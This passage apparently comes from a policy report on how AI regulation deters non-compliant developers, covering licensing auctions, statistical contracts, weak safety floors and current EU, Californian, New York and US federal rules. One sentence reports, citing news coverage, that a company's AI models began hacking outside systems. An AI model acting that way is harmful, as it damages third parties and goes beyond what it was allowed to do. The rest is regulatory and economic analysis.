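| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 10% |

At a cost of 0.5, participation rises from about 31% of developers to 39%. These results are approximate because the formula counts as entrants all developers whose total value is above the threshold cost, even though some of them would lose money.

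The comparison also favors the auction because the alternative is a threshold with no reward. A flat subsidy for every compliant model would raise participation too, so the calculations don't show how much of the gain in participation comes from the contest and how much from the money.

Two other experiments check parts of the theory. In a simulation of 100,000 pairs of developers, a developer earned less if it spent up to 50% more or less than the amount given by the formula. This confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about real companies. The researchers also trained image classifiers to recognize gender, using different racial mixes of training data. As the minority group's share of the data rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption that more spending increases compliance, at least for this kind of requirement.

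### When the regulator measures compliance with error

For their auction, Bornstein and colleagues assume that the regulator measures each model's compliance exactly, with a single score. If there are several requirements, the regulator combines them into a weighted score, so a developer can offset poor privacy with good accuracy. They leave the design of the measurement to future work.

Measurement error weakens the contest. Suppose each score contains a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation equivalent to σ dollars of spending. One more dollar raises the chance of winning by at most 0.28/σ, so it is worth at most 0.28v/σ. In the example above, if σ is $6 million, even a developer that values the premium at $20 million gets back at most 94 cents per extra dollar, so no developer would spend more just to win the premium.

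Measurement error has the opposite effect at the threshold, where developers spend more to reduce their risk of failing. With the same σ and no premium, a developer whose release is worth $100 million would spend about $12 million more than the threshold requires. A developer whose release is worth $60 million would stay out, although it would earn $10 million if the measurement were exact.

Deterrence weakens most because submitting a model to the auction is free, so any chance of passing by mistake gives a developer a reason to submit a non-compliant one. As with free testing, the regulator has to add a fee or a bond.

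Random pairing adds more luck, since the two best models may be paired with each other. Bornstein and colleagues suggest dividing the premium according to rank instead, so that the median developer receives half of it. This removes the luck of the pairing but not the measurement error.

### Many applicants and a limited budget

Regulators may also have to divide a fixed amount of something, such as subsidies, public computing time or places in a trial release. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts*, extend licenses based on e-values, scores that average at most 1 for non-compliant models, to this case. Applicant i pays an entry cost cᵢ and receives a score Eᵢ, and the regulator divides a budget B among the applicants. The method provides two guarantees:

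- **Deterrence:** no non-compliant applicant can expect to receive more than its entry cost.
- **Limited share:** on average, non-compliant applicants receive at most a share Δ of what the regulator pays out.

Deterrence alone doesn't limit the share of the money that goes to non-compliant applicants. If the regulator refunded everyone's entry cost, these applicants would make no profit, but they could still receive most of the money.

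Under the simplest rule that provides both guarantees, the regulator adds up cᵢEᵢ for all applicants and pays nobody if the sum is below C/Δ, where C is the total of all entry costs. If the sum is at least C/Δ, the regulator pays each applicant cᵢEᵢ, reducing all payments in proportion if they exceed the budget. Deterrence holds because a non-compliant applicant never receives more than cᵢEᵢ, which averages at most its entry cost cᵢ.

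To see why the share is limited, let S be the sum of cᵢEᵢ for the non-compliant applicants. Whenever the regulator pays, their share is S divided by a total of at least C/Δ, so it is at most SΔ/C. On average, S is no more than these applicants' entry costs, which total at most C, so their average share is at most Δ.

This proof only adds averages, so it holds however applicants' results depend on each other. That is useful for AI, where many products contain the same underlying model and may pass or fail together. But in a single round, several non-compliant applicants could get lucky at once and take most of the money.

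Chugg and colleagues give two more selective rules. One pays the k applicants with the highest values of cᵢEᵢ, where k is the largest number for which k times the kth-highest value is at least C/Δ. The other pays applicants from the top down until the total reaches C/Δ. The next table puts one of their examples in dollars. It has three applicants, entry costs of $1 million each, a budget of $40 million and Δ = 10%, so C/Δ is $30 million.

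| Rule | Applicant with a score of 20 | Score of 18 | Score of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | $17.4 million | $15.7 million | $7.0 million |
| Pay the k highest | $20 million | $18 million | $0 |
| Pay from the top down | $20 million | $10 million | $0 |

In simulations with 30 applicants and the same 10% limit, non-compliant applicants received less than 4% of the money on average. Limiting their share works better for awarding subsidies than for regulating dangerous capabilities, because a model that receives little money can still do great harm.

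A limited budget can also hurt compliant applicants. Scores grow exponentially with the amount of evidence, so an applicant with a very good model can leave little money for one with a good model. For example, if results follow a bell curve and two models average one and two standard deviations above the limit, then after ten results the first typically scores about 150 and the second about 3 million. If they shared $40 million in proportion to their scores, the first would receive about $2,000.

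Capping the scores fixes this. With a cap of 20 and the same entry costs, both models would typically reach the cap and receive $20 million each. With only these two applicants and Δ = 10%, either one can expect a profit if it has more than a 5% chance of reaching the cap, whatever the other's results. This works for the first two rules in the table, but the top-down rule may stop before it reaches the second applicant.

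If applicants arrive one at a time and the regulator can't revise earlier decisions, the guarantees need a stronger condition. Each non-compliant applicant's score must average at most 1 given everything that has happened so far. If a developer learns the test questions from an earlier applicant, its score no longer meets this condition.

### Why a weak safety floor can backfire

Developers also depend on each other through the supply chain. One company may train a general-purpose model that another adapts into a medical chatbot, and the second company then relies on the first for information about how the model behaves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and the organizations that use the systems.

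A regulator might prefer to set a minimum level of safety, or floor, only for the finished product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak floor of this kind can make the product less safe. In their model, an upstream company first raises safety from 0 to β₀, and a downstream company then raises it to β₁. Revenue increases with the final level of safety, and the companies agree in advance on how to share it. With an equal split and the simplest numbers, their profits are

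upstream: ½β₁ − β₀²

downstream: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The upstream company has a reason to invest because the downstream company adds 0.25 whatever it receives. If the upstream company contributed nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and revenue would fall by half.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The upstream company can now contribute nothing and leave all the work to the downstream company, which still makes a small profit by meeting the requirement alone. The downstream company stops at 0.49 because going further would cost more than it would earn. The next table compares several floors.

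| Floor | Upstream contribution | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the finished product | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the finished product | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 upstream and 1 for the finished product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

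With these numbers, floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety, and the lowest of these reduce it the most. If the floor is below 0.375, the upstream company earns more by investing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor reduces safety unless one company takes all the revenue.

The last row shows that floors for both companies can raise both safety and profits. Each company's work increases the other's revenue, so both would gain if both did more. Neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do more, but the floors require both to do it.

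This is a model of effort, in which the regulator sees the level of safety perfectly and nobody has private knowledge of whether an AI model complies. It helps a regulator decide which companies to regulate, but not how to design a test that deters bad applicants.

The result also depends on how downstream companies respond when they receive a less safe model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one upstream provider and several competing downstream firms, and finds that a downstream floor never reduces investment in safety. The firms in this analysis have their own safety target and voluntarily make up any shortfall. A floor below that target changes nothing, and a floor above it makes the provider's safety work at least as valuable to them as it was without the floor. Tsoy considers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks,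 and assumes perfect enforcement.

A regulator that doesn't know which model fits its industry can add an upstream floor to guard against backfiring. In the example above, requiring the upstream company to reach 0.25 brings the finished product back to 0.5, even with the 0.49 floor in place. In Tsoy's model, an upstream floor doesn't reduce total investment either, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

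## Checking existing AI laws and proposals against the conditions

The AI laws of the EU, California and New York don't require a developer to pass a test before releasing a model, and neither do US federal testing agreements. The developer decides whether to release the model, and the authorities may act later. A developer can therefore almost always bring a non-compliant model to market, so deterrence depends on what it expects to lose afterwards.

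The earlier results suggest six questions to ask about any such arrangement:

1. Does the requirement name a measurable outcome, such as a maximum failure rate?
2. Who produces the evidence?
3. What does a developer pay to enter the market, including any fee or bond?
4. What does it risk by falsely claiming to comply?
5. How likely is the regulator to find out?
6. Would a developer that knows its model fails still expect to gain?

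The next table applies the conditions to the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, California's SB 53 as signed in 2025, New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026, and the federal agreements.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary |
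| Measurable limit on risk | None in the Act; developers set their own | None; developers set their own | None; developers set their own | Unknown, since the metrics are secret |
| Who produces the evidence | Mostly the developer | The developer | The developer | Government testers |
| Cost of entry | Compliance work, no bond | Compliance work, no bond | Compliance work, no bond | Staff time and access |
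| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None under the agreements |
| Main means of detection | Incident reports, demands for information, the regulator's own evaluations | Incident reports, whistleblowers | Incident reports | Tests before and after release |
| Does a developer whose model fails still gain? | Yes, if the saving is large | Usually | Usually | Yes, because a bad result can't stop the release |

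### The EU's duties and its code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks). It presumes a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer has to evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply, but under its safety chapter each developer decides which risks to accept and explains why. The regulator can challenge the explanation but can't calculate a false approval rate, because that requires a limit that every model either meets or doesn't.

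The code improves the evidence by telling companies to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. It makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are so scarce. The EU's AI Office can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it. Giving the office misleading information carries the same 3% maximum fine as breaking the other duties.

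Detection still relies heavily on companies reporting their own incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, much of this duty depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers. Both incidents happened before the AI Office could impose fines, so they show little about how companies will behave now that it can. But a company that reads an unclear definition narrowly can stay silent without clearly breaking the law, so even a large fine would not deter it.

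### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that New York law requires similar documents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, while New York gives them 72 hours, as Fryer mentions in his criticism of the current rules.

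California's law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. A developer that honestly discloses that its model is dangerous has met the disclosure requirement, so the law can't deter developers from releasing dangerous models as such, only from lying, staying silent or breaking their promises.

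A developer breaks SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework, which has the side effect of rewarding vague frameworks. Suppose one company promises to run 5,000 tests and hold back any model that fails more than 1% of them, while another promises to "take appropriate steps" if tests raise concerns. The first company could break its promise far more easily. A regulator could correct this by requiring every framework to state a metric, a number of tests and a pass mark, even if each company still chose its own numbers. Outsiders could then compare the pass marks, and a company with a lenient one would have to defend it.

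Whistleblower protection may do more for detection than the reporting rules. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees knew about the danger long before any regulator could have found it. SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks, so the state can get information without paying inspectors to collect it.

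### Federal tests without consequences

The US federal government has better evidence than the states but less power to use it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI has also renegotiated similar agreements it made with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can therefore look for dangerous abilities that the safeguards in a public version would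 hide.

An executive order in June added a voluntary 30-day review before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. In the earlier notation, every developer holds a license with π(Z) = R for every result Z. A non-compliant developer therefore expects to earn R, the same as a compliant one, however accurate the tests are.

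Voluntary tests could still inform customers if the public knew which models had taken them and how they did. A developer that avoided the tests would then arouse suspicion. But when the White House finalized its testing framework in August, it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not released the framework on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Hiding the test questions makes sense, because developers could train on them. But without the metrics, a developer can't judge in advance whether its model would pass, and customers can't tell what a pass means.

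On September 29, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord on four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws later. These risks may matter to the six companies because they deal with the government constantly, but neither is large or certain enough to deter a company that stands to gain billions by ignoring the accord.

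The testers' independence is also in doubt. Officials at the federal center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Public testers don't need repeat business from developers, but politicians may pressure them to produce favorable results or to keep results quiet.

Congress has considered stronger rules in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four cosponsors introduced on July 23. The bill's full name includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill went from discussion draft to introduction in only seven weeks. It had not become law by early December.

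### How large a saving can the fines deter?

The fine-and-detection condition shows what the maximum fines can achieve. In the EU, the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of global revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a large developer with revenue of $50 billion a year. The 7% maximum that Fryer mentions applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring.

If p is the probability that a violation leads to the maximum fine F, the fine stops deterring once the saving exceeds pF. For the EU, that is

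0.10 × $1.5 billion = $150 million

when p is 10%, and $750 million when p is 50%. The next table adds the two states.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest saving deterred, p = 10% | Largest saving deterred, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (3%) | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $750 million |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |

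The EU fine is large enough to make a company do the paperwork and run the tests, but it may not stop the company from hiding a bad result. If the required evaluations cost $50 million a year, a company would expect to lose money by skipping them even if the chance of a fine were only 10%. Suppose, however, that a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year after running costs, and that fixing a problem would delay it by a month. The delay would cost about $830 million, so a developer that cares only about money would conceal the problem even if it had a 50% chance of paying the maximum fine.

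The real EU limits are probably lower than those in the table. The Act bases the fine on revenue in the previous financial year, which for a fast-growing company may be far below its current annual rate. If the previous year's revenue was $15 billion, the maximum fine falls to $450 million and the two limits fall to $45 million and $225 million. Regulators also rarely start with the maximum fine.

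The power to withdraw a model strengthens deterrence. If a model earns $5 billion a year in Europe after costs, and the AI Office would take it off the market for a year as well as imposing the $1.5 billion fine, the developer stands to lose $6.5 billion. That would deter it from breaking the rules to save up to $650 million if the chance of being penalized is 10%, or up to $3.25 billion if the chance is 50%. For large developers, the threat of losing the market is therefore a stronger deterrent than the fine, provided they believe the EU would cut off a product its own businesses rely on.

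In California, a 10% chance of being fined would deter a developer that saves $10 million by breaking the rules only if the fines covered at least 100 separate violations. Deterrence there depends more on how courts count violations than on the amount of each fine. The state fines are so small relative to the covered companies' revenue that most deterrence has to come from lawsuits, investors and bad publicity.

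### The case for disclosure laws

A disclosure law can be worth having even if it fails the sixth question, because companies otherwise make few statements specific enough to be proven false. Once a company has published a safety framework, investigators can compare it with internal test results, and a court can treat a discrepancy as deception. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

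Disclosure also provides the numbers needed for stricter regulation. A regulator needs to know current models' failure rates before it can choose a sensible maximum, and it needs some idea of what testing costs and what approval is worth before it can set a fee or fine. State laws also let governments compare approaches before settling on one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes US states as trying out different kinds of AI legislation, while governments still disagree about definitions and which models to cover. If Congress had set a pass mark in 2023, it would probably have chosen a test that is now too easy.

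Gillian Hadfield makes the most developed version of this argument in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), which revives a 2023 proposal she made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly for a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, where the data came from, which tests they had run, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential, so developers couldn't use the risk of rivals learning from it as an excuse to withhold it. Developers wouldn't have to meet any standard, but the government would punish incomplete or fraudulent reports.

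Business customers would also face penalties for buying access to an unregistered model. This makes the register much stronger than an ordinary disclosure law, because every customer has a reason to check that a model is registered, and an unregistered developer loses its market. The government could suspend a registration if it discovered a serious danger, such as when one developer reports an ability that others have not yet tested for. If suspension would cost a developer $10 billion in profit, a 10% chance of suspension would deter violations that save up to $1 billion, about 10,000 times as much as a single California fine with the same probability.

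The register would still depend on what developers choose to look for. A company that never tests for a dangerous ability can truthfully report that it knows of none. Hadfield asks developers to list the tests they have run, so officials could at least notice when a company had skipped a test its competitors consider essential. They could then make that test compulsory, so a disclosure law can lead to a requirement with a pass mark.

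### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic now considers disclosure insufficient. In June 2026, it proposed mandatory tests and civil penalties tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, as Quartz (2026) reported. The plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's proposal from the same month included an outside evaluator that couldn't block anything. A test affects what a non-compliant developer can expect to earn only if failing it can lead to a release being blocked or reversed.

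In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and control over the overall pace of development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the legislation would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases.

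The waiting period is the easiest part to measure. An inspector can check a date against logs of how a company used its model, but the law would have to define what counts as a new model and what counts as using it for development. Otherwise a company could call a large advance a minor update. The risk assessments are harder to enforce, for the same reason as the EU's, unless the law states what level of risk is acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly points out that under OpenAI's plan, policymakers would still have to define thresholds and build the institutions that assess models.

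Embedded evaluators could strengthen deterrence the most, because outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company uses a model internally. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue would gain $2 billion by ignoring a 90-day wait.

| Chance of being caught | Fine needed | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | 40% |
| 50% | $4 billion | 8% |
| 90% | $2.2 billion | 4.4% |

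Legislatures are unlikely to approve a fine of 40% of revenue, but 4.4% is close to the EU's existing maximum. The calculation assumes that evaluators report what they see to someone who can impose the fine. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, but METR's assessment of the company showed how much influence a developer keeps when it chooses the evaluator and controls publication. The law would have to give evaluators the right to report directly to the government, and someone other than the developer should appoint them.

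A power to block releases would bring the AI rules much closer to this report's basic model and its condition αR ≤ C. With prizes in the billions, the test would have to be very strict or come with a large bond. The government would also have to publish the pass mark in advance, because if officials could decide case by case, a non-compliant developer might spend money on lobbying instead of repairs.

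A rule that blocks training is harder to fit into this framework, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Officials would have to judge the developer's security, its plans and the behavior of its earlier models, which is more like inspecting conduct than testing a product. Wrongful refusals would be hard to discover, because the blocked model would never be built and tested.

### Is it regulatory capture?

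David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company shapes the rules to suit itself. His main argument, as VandeHei and Allen quote it, is that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies, but a law imposes them on start-ups only if it covers start-ups. In October, Sacks objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, because it would treat every model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He is right that a fixed threshold reaches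 smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years.

Lawmakers can fix this without giving up the rest of the plan. California's strictest duties apply only to developers whose models used more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so a start-up can train a large model without facing them. But a small company can also build a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. For those models, subsidized testing with a refundable bond answers Sacks's objection better than an exemption does.

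Some people who want more regulation also criticize Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic's position on state laws is some evidence against the charge that it wants easy rules. Quartz reports that the company wants those laws to remain until Congress passes something at least as strict. A company seeking lighter duties would more likely ask Congress to override them at once.

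Amodei's motives don't determine whether the rules would work. A company can sincerely want regulation and still propose tests that happen to suit its own models, and a self-interested proposal can still deter bad applicants. Lawmakers can guard against capture by having an independent body choose the pass marks and assign the evaluators, since those are the decisions a leading developer could most easily use to its own advantage.
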